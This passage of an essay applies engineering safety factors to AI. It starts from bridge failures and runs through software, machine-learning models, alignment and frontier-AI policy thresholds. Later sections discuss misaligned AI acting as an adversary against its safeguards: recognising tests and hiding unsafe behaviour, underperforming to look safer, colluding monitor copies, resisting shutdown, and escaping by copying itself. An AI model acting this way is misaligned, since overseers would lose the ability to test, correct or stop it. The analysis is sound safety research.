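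The pattern also implied, as AISC (2006) noted, that another major failure should have occurred around 2000. In the 1990s, some engineers suspected it would be a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck. American Scientist's *Past and Future Failures* (2004) instead counted footbridges as the latest example. London's Millennium Bridge had swayed badly when it opened in 2000, but it did not collapse. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, Discover suggested that the predicted failure might have arrived seven years late. That bridge was a steel truss from the 1960s, and investigators blamed connecting plates about half as thick as they should have been. If any of these would confirm the theory, it doesn't predict very much. Sibly and Walker had offered the timing only as "a point for discussion."

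The idea that success leads designers to reduce the margin is more convincing than the 30-year cycle. It fits Tacoma Narrows well. The Royal Commission on the Quebec Bridge reported that built-up columns had been so uniformly successful for 25 years that practicing engineers had little doubt about them. The Commission could find no other explanation for Szlapka's failure to test his lattice theory against different assumptions. The Tay Bridge fits less well, because its main problem was that the designer had not properly allowed for wind.

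We can't tell from Sibly's cases how often this process ends in disaster, though, because he chose bridges that had collapsed. The Golden Gate Bridge was also much slimmer than its predecessors, and is still standing. To estimate the risk, someone would have to follow every type of bridge as it became longer or lighter, including the types that never failed.

### Gross errors

Engineers call a serious mistake, such as a missing calculation or a badly designed connection, a "gross error", as opposed to ordinary variation in loads and materials. The best-known survey of such errors dates from the 1970s, when Miroslav Matousek and Jörg Schneider of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich examined about 800 cases of structural damage and traced most of them to human error. *Analysis of Events in Recent Structural Failures* cites their work along with A. C. Walker's study of 120 failures.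 Such surveys commonly attribute roughly 70 to 90% of failures to error.

These percentages are rough. Investigators decide what counts as an error already knowing that the structure failed, and they would probably find mistakes in many sound buildings if they looked as hard. The failures surveyed are also rare events. Thoft-Christensen reports that structural failures killed an average of 14 people a year in Britain in the early 1970s, about half of them during construction. Fire at home was about 50 times as deadly as structural failure per hour of exposure.

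Still, if most failures come from mistakes, engineers may be focusing too much on their factors. In 1993 Thorburn and MacArthur argued that overemphasis on partial factors hides the greatest danger to the public, which is gross error in design or construction. In their view, adjusting the factors affects a structure's cost and how well it works in normal use. Changing a load factor from 1.5 to 1.6 would not have saved the Hyatt walkways. Thoft-Christensen points out that newer codes are more complex and easier to misinterpret, so more refined rules might even cause some errors.

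However, the surveys don't show that factors matter little. Ordinary variation may cause few failures because the factors are large enough to cover it. Suppose that ten buildings collapse over a century, nine (90%) because of errors and one because of an unusually high load on unusually weak steel. If a committee then lowers the factor, and over the next century high loads bring down 20 buildings while errors again bring down nine, the share caused by errors falls to less than a third.

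A large factor also absorbs some errors, even if NASA's engineers are right that nobody should plan on it. If a mistake leaves a part with a fraction of its intended strength, the part survives its expected load as long as the factor is larger than one divided by that fraction:

| Strength left after the mistake | Factor needed to survive the expected load |
|---|---|
| 80% | More than 1.25 |
| 67% | More than 1.5 |
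| 50% | More than 2 |
| 30% | More than 3.3 |

The Victorian boilers that ran for years with badly undersized parts probably survived for this reason. The Royal Commission on the Quebec Bridge similarly concluded that engineers could build a safe bridge of that span, but would need considerably more metal than if they understood large columns better.

Engineers depend on someone else checking their work to catch errors too large for any practical factor of safety to cover. The Quebec Bridge nearly had such a check. In July 1903 the Canadian government's bridge engineer, Robert Douglas, criticized Cooper's high stresses. The department's chief engineer, Collingwood Schreiber, then proposed hiring another specialist to examine each drawing. Cooper protested that this would make him "a subordinate, which I cannot accept," and Phoenix complained about delay. The government dropped the idea, and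 Douglas had no further authority over the bridge.

A second engineer might have missed the weak lattice, since the theories of the time differed widely. But adding up the weight from the drawings would have revealed the other error by early 1905, before workers put up any of the main span. The Commission advised consulting several engineers about the unproven features of an entirely new kind of problem before starting to build.

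## Whether software, learned models and alignment can have a margin

Advanced AI is also an entirely new kind of problem, and nobody can make it safer by adding metal. Working out what makes a margin possible in a structure helps show whether AI could have some other kind of reserve.

The rod from the earlier examples holds a machine weighing 50 kN and breaks at 200 kN. Its factor of 4 is useful to an engineer because five conditions hold:

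1. The load has a name and a limit. The designer knows that the machine's weight pulls on the rod and that the pull won't exceed 50 kN. At Tacoma Narrows the engineers had a figure for the wind's steady push but none for flutter.
2. More strength means more safety. A thicker rod can hold anything that a thinner one can. Flutter is an exception, because extra strength alone doesn't prevent it.
3. Small errors have small effects. A rod whose cross-section is 1% smaller than planned is about 1% weaker. Thin cylinders are an awkward case, since a slight dent can cost them most of their strength.
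4. The load does not seek out the weak point. Gravity pulls no harder on a rod with a hidden crack than on a sound one, but a saboteur who knew about the crack would go straight to it.
5. Test conditions resemble use. The Comet's test fuselage broke this condition, because earlier strength tests had made it more resistant to fatigue than the airliners in service.

Few structures meet all five conditions perfectly, and engineers can allow for a weak condition if they know about it, as they do with thin cylinders. But each unmet condition makes the ratio of strength to load a poorer guide to safety.

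### Software

The computer scientist John Regehr writes in *Margin in Software Systems* that a program has a margin of safety S against some load only if someone can quantify the largest expected load, Lmax, and show that the program works properly at (1 + S) × Lmax. S is the factor of safety minus one. If a website expects at most 10,000 visitors a minute and its engineers have shown that it works with 15,000, the factor of safety is 1.5 and S is 0.5.

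By this definition many programs have a margin for at least one kind of load:

- **Computing time.** Some programs, such as flight controls, have to finish each calculation by a deadline. They are sure to do so as long as they use less than a certain share of the processor's time. If that share is 70% and the program uses 50%, every calculation could take 40% longer.
- **Memory.** Regehr's own laptop had enough memory to keep running for quite a while with faulty programs that never released the memory they had finished with.
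- **Corrupted data.** Error-correcting codes add spare bits to a message, so that the receiver can reconstruct it when a limited number of bits are wrong.
- **Compromised computers.** A suitably designed network gives correct results if fewer than a third of its computers are faulty or hostile. A network of ten can tolerate three.

Space agencies write such margins into their rules. A European handbook, ECSS (2013), covers margins for processor load, memory, numerical accuracy and the timing of interfaces. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center sets margins that shrink as a project advances, presumably because engineers learn how much the software really needs:

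| Resource | Critical design review | Test readiness review | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random access memory | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Rewritable permanent memory (EEPROM) | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Processor use | – | 35% | 25% |

Encryption keys have a margin even against an adversary. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. If trying every 80-bit key were the most attackers could manage, trying every 128-bit key would take 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) times as much work. This margin covers only attackers who try keys one by one, not those who steal the key or find a mathematical shortcut.

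None of these reserves protects against a mistake in the program itself. Suppose a bank's software should pay out only if the customer's balance is greater than the withdrawal. If a programmer types "<" instead of ">", that one wrong character will make the software refuse customers who have the money and pay customers who don't, and a faster processor would not prevent this.

David Parnas, a software engineer who resigned from an advisory panel on US missile defense in 1985, explained in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) how software differs from older engineering products. Those products mostly behave continuously, so small changes in input cause small changes in output. An engineer who keeps every part within its normal range can use mathematics to rule out surprises. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and the functions that describe it are not continuous.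 Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also noted that digital systems respond discontinuously.

This makes each test much less informative. A rod that holds 75 kN will also hold 74, but a program that handles a $75 payment correctly may fail at $74 if some line of code treats that amount differently. Testers therefore have to rely on large numbers of realistic trials. Some aircraft equipment must have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. To be 95% confident of that from testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours of running without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

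Faster computers have made long simulated tests easier to run. But looking back at their paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment reliably recognizes a wrong answer. They still thought that some requirements were impossible to demonstrate before a system went into use.

Mathematical proof can remove some of these doubts, but it does not create a margin. Regehr cites CompCert, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, and seL4, the core of an operating system, both of which have proofs of correctness. The proofs do not cover the other tools that turn the code into a running program, so a fault in one of those tools would invalidate the safety argument for either.

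Regehr would like browsers to come with a statement that they probably have no more than 25 exploitable flaws of a certain kind left, and that they are secure with up to 70. That would be a margin of 70 ÷ 25 − 1 = 1.8. Software makers usually can't offer such a margin, because an attacker often needs only one flaw to take over the whole system.

Yet most software works well enough for people to depend on it. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, gave part of the credit to over-engineering. Programmers check for errors that other code should already have caught, put time limits on messages, and run audit programs that reset suspicious records to safe values. In one system, such audits had lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. Hoare compared over-engineering to the legal safety factors for bridges and called it extremely effective, but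 saw no clear way to quantify it. He also warned that the extra code could eventually add to the problem it was meant to solve.

Hoare's other explanation was that people use a program in much the same few ways, so its makers and early customers soon find the errors that matter. A typical remaining error might show up once in 5,000 years. If customers report 100 new errors of this kind each year, the program must contain about half a million. These errors do little harm as long as people keep using the program as before. But an attacker will search for inputs that nobody has used before, and may need to find only one error.

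### Learned models

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, whereas in machine learning a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. Kush Varshney of IBM and Homa Alemzadeh of the University of Virginia tried to adapt several ideas from safety engineering, including the factor of safety, to such models.

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, start from a model's risk, which is the average cost of its errors. The risk depends on where people use the model, and the conditions there may differ from the training examples. They write θ for whatever is unknown about those conditions, R(h, θ) for the risk of a model h under them, and R\*(θ) for the risk of the best model anyone could have chosen if they had known θ. Their "safety reserves" are then:

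- as a factor, the largest value of R(h, θ) ÷ R\*(θ) across all the possible conditions
- as a margin, the largest value of R(h, θ) − R\*(θ)

The designer picks the model that makes one of these as small as possible. Suppose two models for reading medical scans might go to any of three hospitals, with these invented error rates:

| Hospital | Best possible model | Model A | Model B | A ÷ best | B ÷ best |
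|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Rural | 4% | 12% | 6% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Veterans' | 5% | 10% | 7% | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Model A is better for the university hospital. But its worst ratio is 3.0, compared with 1.5 for Model B, so a cautious designer who doesn't know where the model will be used should choose B. Like extra steel, this protection has a drawback, which here is one more error in every hundred scans at the university.

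The resemblance to a factor of safety is limited, however, because the ratio compares a model with the best possible model, not a strength with a load. A rod with a factor of 1 is about to break, while a model with a ratio of 1 is as good as any model could be. If even the best model misread 30% of scans, a model with a ratio of 1 would still be dangerous. The designer also has to know the range of possible conditions in advance, and a hospital with an unfamiliar scanner might fall outside it.

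Varshney and Alemzadeh propose another factor, for fairness. The risk of harm to a protected group, such as a racial minority, should be at most 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. This limits inequality but not the overall level of harm, so a model that harms 50% of the protected group and 40% of everyone else would pass.

A more natural measure of strength might be the model's distance from a wrong answer. A model that sorts images into dogs and bears in effect draws a boundary between them. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that an image's distance from this boundary is a reasonable guide to confidence where there are plenty of training examples. Where there are few or none, the boundary's position depends on assumptions built into the model, so the distance means very little. A strange image can lie far from the boundary just because it is unlike anything in the training data. For rare combinations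 of features, they recommend always asking a person to check.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reaches a similar view of the whole field. Engineers can't collect an example of every possible input, so safety depends on assuming that the model behaves smoothly between the examples it has. Smooth behavior is hard to ensure for some kinds of model. One system that told bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. A picture of a dog in the snow differs only slightly from the training pictures, but the difference could be enough to change the system's answer.

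People can also look for such weaknesses deliberately. An adversarial attack alters an image, for example by putting a few stickers on the object photographed, so that a model misclassifies it. By the time of the National Academies report, the best models had not got much beyond 70% accuracy on a well-known benchmark for resisting these attacks. Some mathematical methods can prove that a model's answer won't change as long as the total alteration to the pixels stays below a stated size. Such a proof gives a real margin. If attackers could alter an image by at most 1 unit and the proof held up to 2, the factor of safety would be 2. But the methods did not scale to large models, and the proof covers only alterations below the stated size. Fog or a different camera angle can change far more of the pixels.

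Testing also has the problem of distribution shift, which occurs when people use a system in conditions that differ from those in which developers trained or tested it. Developers can add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs, and test it on some examples. The test result is reliable only if those examples represent the unfamiliar inputs the system will receive in use, and the National Academies point out that nobody can check this before the system goes into use.

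The report leaves open whether such systems can have a margin, and recommends building caution into the rest of the machine. A self-driving car that can't identify something 100 meters ahead should slow down, and if the object might move, the car should keep well away from it. That distance is measured in meters and more of it is safer, so the car has a margin that its vision model lacks.

This works because the car's designers know it will drive on roads. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that nobody can properly evaluate the risks of a general-purpose model until its developer defines the conditions in which it is meant to operate. Otherwise there are too many uses, each with its own dangers, and the evaluator is like an engineer who hasn't been told what load a structure must carry.

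### The case against a margin for alignment

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. His colleagues there built things that had to work the first time, including a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes (2026) says they knew exactly what the device had to do and what conditions it would meet. They used models to predict its performance from the tolerances of its parts and to find where it needed margins and backups. They compared these predictions with large numbers of test measurements, because a mismatch could expose something the models had left out.

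Byrnes doubts that anyone could do the first of these things for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that could do practically any intellectual work that people do. Suppose an AGI had the job of founding and running a company as successful as Amazon. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because the business did not exist. The AGI would likewise be valuable because it could work out what to do when its owners could not. Nobody can specify its decisions the way a bridge designer can specify how far a deck may sway under a given wind.

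Some readers replied that engineers could start with narrower tasks, such as making a model resist a certain kind of hacking 99.99% of the time. Byrnes thinks this is better than nothing, but compares it to designing a car on a dry, warm, indoor track at under 10 km/h. The car could be extremely reliable there and still crash at high speed in cold rain. He accepts that developers can make language models reliable at a specific task in a specific situation. In unfamiliar situations the models sometimes go wrong, and he noted that after years of work, users could still trick every one of them into breaking its rules.

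Byrnes also uses the track as an analogy for safety testing of AGI. Developers can test a system in a closed environment where it can do little harm. The first time that AGIs can spread around the world, invent new technologies and seize power permanently, they will be in a very different environment, and there may be no second attempt. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* attributes most of the difficulty of alignment to having to succeed on the "first critical try." Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

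The history of structures supports part of this argument. Victorian engineers had margins before they had good theories, so deep understanding isn't always necessary. But they found their factors of safety by building many bridges and boilers, some of which failed, and after each failure there were still people alive who could revise the factors.

Whether alignment allows the same kind of learning depends on how smoothly AI changes as it improves. Byrnes considers the objection that developers will move up in small steps and fix problems as they appear. He compares this to checking whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere by testing one at a tenth of the planned power, then one at two-tenths. Testing small bombs would not reveal the danger if ignition starts only above a certain size. Boeing also raised the load on the 787's wing in steps of 10%, but its engineers could compare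 the results of each step with a detailed prediction, and the wing was in a test rig with nobody on board.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful about small steps. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025), he expects future AGIs to be largely scaled-up versions of current models, so researchers could develop and check safety methods on current ones. This seems a fair reason to think today's tests are informative. It doesn't rule out a threshold at which a system first becomes able to escape control, since that depends on the system's opportunities as well as its design.

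The lack of earlier cases also makes it hard to choose a number. Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats that figure as an inspiration for alignment but not as a target, because three things are missing:

- Base rates. Insurers know how often ships sink, but nobody has a record of how often very capable AI systems turn against their developers.
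- Well-defined failure modes. An engineer can calculate separate factors for a beam's yielding and its buckling. There is no agreed list of ways for alignment to fail.
- Stable conditions. Steel behaves next year as it does now, while AI systems, their users and their surroundings keep changing.

Navaie instead proposes demanding stronger evidence for claims whose failure would be more severe or harder to reverse. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer makes the same complaint about missing data. Assessors of oil refineries usually have years of records and detailed models of what causes accidents. Nobody has built a superintelligent machine, so there are no past cases to consult.

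#### An adversary inside the system

Misaligned AI could also break the condition that the load does not seek out the weak point. A safeguard that fails on one input in a million will fail about once in a million uses if the inputs arrive at random, but someone who finds the bad input can make it fail every time. A capable system with aims of its own might do the same to the safeguards placed on it, by behaving well until it found a situation where they would not work.

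Parnas faced a similar problem with missile defense. The enemy would choose the missiles, the decoys and the moment of attack, and could disable some of the computers. Nobody could test the software under realistic conditions, and the battle would be over before programmers could fix anything. Parnas concluded that no one could ever be confident the software would work. He was assessing software that people would write to counter a known enemy, whereas the developers of a misaligned AI might not know that they had an adversary.

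Such a system could also undermine the tests, because a model, unlike a rod, might recognize a test and hide its unsafe behavior. Navaie therefore warns that a pass may itself be a sign of deception. A pass can sometimes count in a model's favor, but it is weaker evidence when the system has both a reason and the ability to cheat. Researchers also can't test the system to failure, as Boeing did with the 777's wings, if failure could be catastrophic.

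The ExxonMobil engineer describes how developers could make this worse by accident. Refinery engineers separate evident failures, such as a flat tire on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Developers sometimes test whether a model will deceive them when it has the opportunity. If it does, the failure is evident. But if they then train the model to pass such tests, they may teach it to deceive them more skillfully, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

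#### Copies that fail together

Engineers often protect against a part's failure by adding another part. Several AI models could similarly monitor each other, and one reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that a data center full of mostly aligned AIs would have useful redundancy. Suppose each of three monitors misses 1% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, all three will miss one dangerous action in a million. If the monitors are identical copies and respond in the same way, all three will miss the same 1%, so the second and third add no protection.

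Experience with software suggests that the second figure could be closer to the truth. Khlaaf points out that hardware parts fail at random, for example from radiation, while software failures are systematic. Two copies of a program contain the same mistake. Knight and Leveson observed in 1986 that even programs written by separate teams for the same task can fail in the same way. If just a tenth of each monitor's misses came from a weakness that all three shared, they would all miss about one dangerous action in a thousand. That is ten times better than one monitor, but a thousand times worse than if their misses were independent. Unlike faulty valves, copies of a misaligned AI might also cooperate.

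### The case for one

#### Approximately right aims

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that developers have room for error in how they first build an AI. An AI is corrigible if it helps people correct it, including when they change its aims or switch it off. Christiano thinks a sufficiently corrigible AI would tend to become more so, because it would help its developers find and fix its remaining faults. He calls the range of good enough starting points a broad basin of attraction, like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim.

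This is the closest thing to a margin that anyone has proposed for alignment as a whole. In a toy version, an AI's aims start with an error, and each round of correction replaces the error with its square. An error of 0.5 becomes 0.25, then 0.06, and soon nearly vanishes, while an error of 1.2 becomes 1.44, then 2.07, and keeps growing. The rim of the basin is at 1, so developers who expected an error of no more than 0.5 would have a factor of safety of 2. A system inside the rim would also have no motive to hide its faults, which would remove much of the problem of an inside adversary.

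Nobody knows how far a model's aims can be from the intended ones before correction no longer brings them back, or whether real systems have any such margin. Critics argue that developers can reward a model for accepting correction but can't directly measure why it did so. For a while, a model that aims to be corrected looks the same as one that accepts correction only until it has a better opportunity to resist. A model's aims might also drift as it learns.

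Max Harms, another researcher, accepts that there may be a basin but does not expect ordinary training to put a system inside it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms worries that any goal other than corrigibility, even making the world good, gives an AI a reason to resist being switched off, and so proposes making corrigibility the only goal. Essentially no experiments had been done on the idea at the time of the interview.

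Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that an AI can be corrigible in the off-switch game, a simplified mathematical model of whether a machine will let a person turn it off. The AI ranks five goals, including deferring to people, keeping the switch available, telling the truth and doing its task, and weights them far enough apart that a lower goal can't outweigh a higher one. The proof shows that corrigibility is logically consistent. Developers would need to build an AI with those goals in that order to use the result, but they can't yet specify a trained model's goals that precisely.

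#### Listing what must not happen

Another hope is that people can specify forbidden outcomes even if they can't specify good decisions. Nobody can tell a company's founder what to do every day, but the law forbids many actions. In Khlaaf's example of a self-driving car, the system requirement is to choose the right lane for a turn. The safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 meters per second squared. A car that never forced anyone above 1 meter per second squared in realistic tests would have a factor of safety of 2.

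Byrnes replies that a list of prohibitions doesn't solve the problem for AGI. If the system obeys only the letter of the list, it will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, one rule against doing bad things is enough, but nobody knows how to make a system reliably obey that rule either.

Barak argues that a long rulebook can be useful. Countries and companies run on detailed rules, with courts to settle the unclear cases, and Barak wants AI systems to follow a specification exactly where it is clear and interpret it as an ordinary reasonable person would where it isn't. Developers should be able to make this compliance as reliable as a task requires, perhaps by devoting more computing power to safety for more dangerous tasks. More computing power would then give more protection, as more steel does in a structure. Barak says nobody knows how to do this yet. Airlines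 now have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took them 50 years to cut the death rate per kilometer by a factor of about 100, even though they could judge every flight by whether it landed safely.

Byrnes's reply is more convincing against rules that an AI has to interpret than against physical limits. Engineers can specify how much electricity a data center may draw, or build a switch that cuts its power and can't be reached through any network. They understand switches well and can test them thousands of times. Physical limits like these would give a margin on what a system can do, whatever its aims. But someone would still have to notice the danger in time and be willing to press the switch, and doing so wouldn't stop a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

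#### Systems that tolerate change

A third argument is that learned systems tolerate changes better than the machines people compare them with. Doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks without redesigning the rest could destroy it. Researchers can often double a model's size or its training data and get a model that works as well or better. They can also swap some of its parts without wrecking it. The argument concludes that if AI is this tolerant, small mistakes in alignment may also do little harm.

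Defenders of the rocket comparison reply that it was about steering. A rocket with perfect engines will still miss the moon if someone doubles one of the numbers in its course, unless it can correct itself on the way. A model's ability to write good code after such a change is evidence about its abilities, but people are worried about an able system with the wrong aims. A model that tolerates random changes may also still fail under deliberately chosen ones, such as the stickers that fool vision models.

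The reply shows only that tests of ability can't establish whether aims are fragile. To find out, researchers would have to make small changes to a model's training and see whether its behavior also changed only slightly, including in situations unlike those in the training.

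## Writing a margin into the rules for frontier AI models

Regulators and AI companies have already written one kind of margin into their rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could do serious harm without stronger safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The margin is how far below the threshold a model performs in tests.

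In structural terms, the model's ability corresponds to the load and the threshold to the strength, so the factor of safety is the threshold divided by the model's measured ability.

This margin measures a model's inability to do harm, not its alignment. A model with terrible aims would have a large margin if it had little skill, and a highly skilled model would have none even if its aims were excellent. The rule works like a weight limit on a bridge, which keeps heavy trucks off without making the bridge stronger.

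### The European Code's safety margin

The closest thing to a codified factor of safety is in the European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which gives AI companies a way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. In a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting describe the Code as voluntary and say they assumed the chapter's duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code.

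Measure 4.1 of the chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, tells companies how to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. For each major risk, a company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It explains how it will use the tiers and why they keep the risk acceptable. It then applies them with a "safety margin", which has to allow for three groups of uncertainties:

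| What is uncertain | Examples in the Code | Similar problem in a structure |
|---|---|---|
| The source of the risk | The model becomes more capable after the assessment | Someone hangs a heavier machine on the rod |
| The assessment | Tests don't bring out everything the model can do, or similar assessments have been inaccurate | The designer underestimates the load, as at Quebec |
| The safeguards | Someone gets around them, switches them off or subverts them | The steel is weaker than specified |

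The Code sets no number for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate" for the risk. Before putting a model on the market, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report detailing its margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. Officials can question a margin but have no minimum to compare it with, so two companies could choose very different margins for the same risk and both believe they had complied.

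There is a reasonable case for leaving the number open, since nobody has the evidence to choose one. The engineers who advised the Royal Commission on iron bridges also disagreed widely, but the Commission could compare their answers because they all measured strength and load in tons. The Code's companies don't share a unit, so their answers can't be compared in the same way.

The three groups also use up the same margin, as the three errors did in the overloaded strut. Suppose a company decides that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete software tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours. In tests, its model completes 25-hour tasks, which gives a factor of safety of 4. With better prompts and tools, it would have completed 40-hour tasks, which reduces the factor to 2.5. If later improvements add 50%, the model reaches 60 hours and the factor falls to 1.67.

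Weak safeguards don't fit into this calculation, because switching off a filter doesn't help a model finish longer tasks. Safeguards matter most once a model has passed the threshold, and a company would need another way to measure their reserve.

Companies may also base their tiers on a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, but the Code doesn't require this, so alignment is an optional part of the calculation. Alignment can still affect the result, because a model that deliberately did badly in a test would appear to have a larger margin than it has.

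### Anthropic's early buffer

In September 2023, two years before the Code, Anthropic tried a more specific rule. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy required new tests for dangerous abilities each time a model's effective compute rose fourfold, even during training. Effective compute is the amount of computing used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in method. If a company doubles the computing and uses a method twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

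The policy also called for tests every three months, because developers can make a model more useful by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools, without another large training run. The tests were supposed to give warning early enough that the model would not reach the dangerous level before the next round. A revision in October 2024 kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the testing interval to six months.

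The fourfold figure limited how much a model could grow between tests, but it was not a factor of safety of 4. An engineer who inspects a crack every 4,000 flights still needs to know how long the crack can become before the part breaks. Similarly, Anthropic needed to estimate how much more effective compute would make a harmless model dangerous, and nobody had a reliable way to do so.

Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the policy now has no threshold for cyberattacks. In an earlier version, Anthropic had described the worrying abilities, such as discovering new chains of software flaws, but said that the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0 removed the category without settling either question. Anthropic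 still tests its models' hacking skills, but no result commits it to adding safeguards, so there is no threshold from which to measure a margin.

Anterola and colleagues compare this with the policies of two other companies. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives enough help with major cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale." OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the higher one, Critical, if it can attack many well-protected real systems without human help.

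These definitions would help someone decide whether a model had crossed a line, but they are much less help in deciding how far below the line it is, because "severe" and "reasonably hardened" have no units. Google DeepMind's definition depends on harm and OpenAI's on ability, so the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

### How fast the gap closes

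The load on a rod usually stays about the same, but AI models keep improving. The evaluation group METR tracks this improvement with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

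If the threshold is also a task length, the time until models reach it is:

months left = 3.6 × log₂(factor of safety)

| Factor of safety today | Months until models reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 12 |

Aircraft designers have used a factor of 1.5 for more than 90 years, but on this trend an AI developer would use up that margin in about two months, and a factor of 10 in a year.

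The trend describes successive models, so it doesn't mean that a model already in use doubles its ability every 3.6 months. That model's margin shrinks more slowly, as people find better prompts and build better tools for it. A developer's next model is the one likely to use up the margin.

The time between assessments therefore matters as much as the starting factor. On this trend, the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 in three months, 3.2 in six months and 10 in a year. A developer that tests every six months and wants a factor of at least 1.5 left at the end would have to start with about 4.8. The Code calls for companies to review their whole safety framework at least once a year. Because so much can change in a year, it is sensible that the Code also requires a full assessment of each model before it goes on the market and lighter tests at set points during development.

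The Code also deals with the erosion more directly. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. If they can foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, they must act before going further. This expresses the margin as time, which may be more useful than a ratio. If a company needs six months to build stronger safeguards, it should start while the factor is still at least 3.2.

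These calculations treat every doubling as an equal step, which may be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Above that range, difficulty rose more steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model at 5 minutes with a threshold at 20 minutes would have a nominal factor of 4 but almost no margin in practice.

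A time horizon is also the length of task that a model completes half the time, but an attacker may need only one success. If a model succeeds at a longer task one time in ten and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A threshold set at the 50% level could therefore be reached too late to prevent harms that people can attempt repeatedly.

Long tasks are also expensive to measure. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per person per task, takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. At the current pace, models' time horizons could double twice while someone prepares the tests.

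### Measuring ability by perplexity

Margins would be easier to compare if all the companies used one scale. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as that scale (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as someone guessing a coin toss. Developers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss is better. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge collection of text.

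Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.70 to 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models in that range to be better at recognizing when they are being tested, and today's alignment checks to work less well. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

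OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea a week later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would let the limits rise as safety methods improve. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

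The proposal resembles engineering practice in holding down the load until someone has demonstrated more strength. It also has an advantage over limits on computing power. A more efficient training method can produce a better model with the same computing power, and the lower loss would reveal the improvement. METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around.

A margin would still be hard to express on this scale. The range Pachocki singles out is only 0.02 wide, so a factor of 1.5 would make no sense, and the margin would have to be a small difference in loss. To choose that difference, developers would need to know which abilities appear at which loss, just as engineers know from testing similar steel how much stress will make the rod yield. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection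 that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss for the models already on OpenAI's chart.

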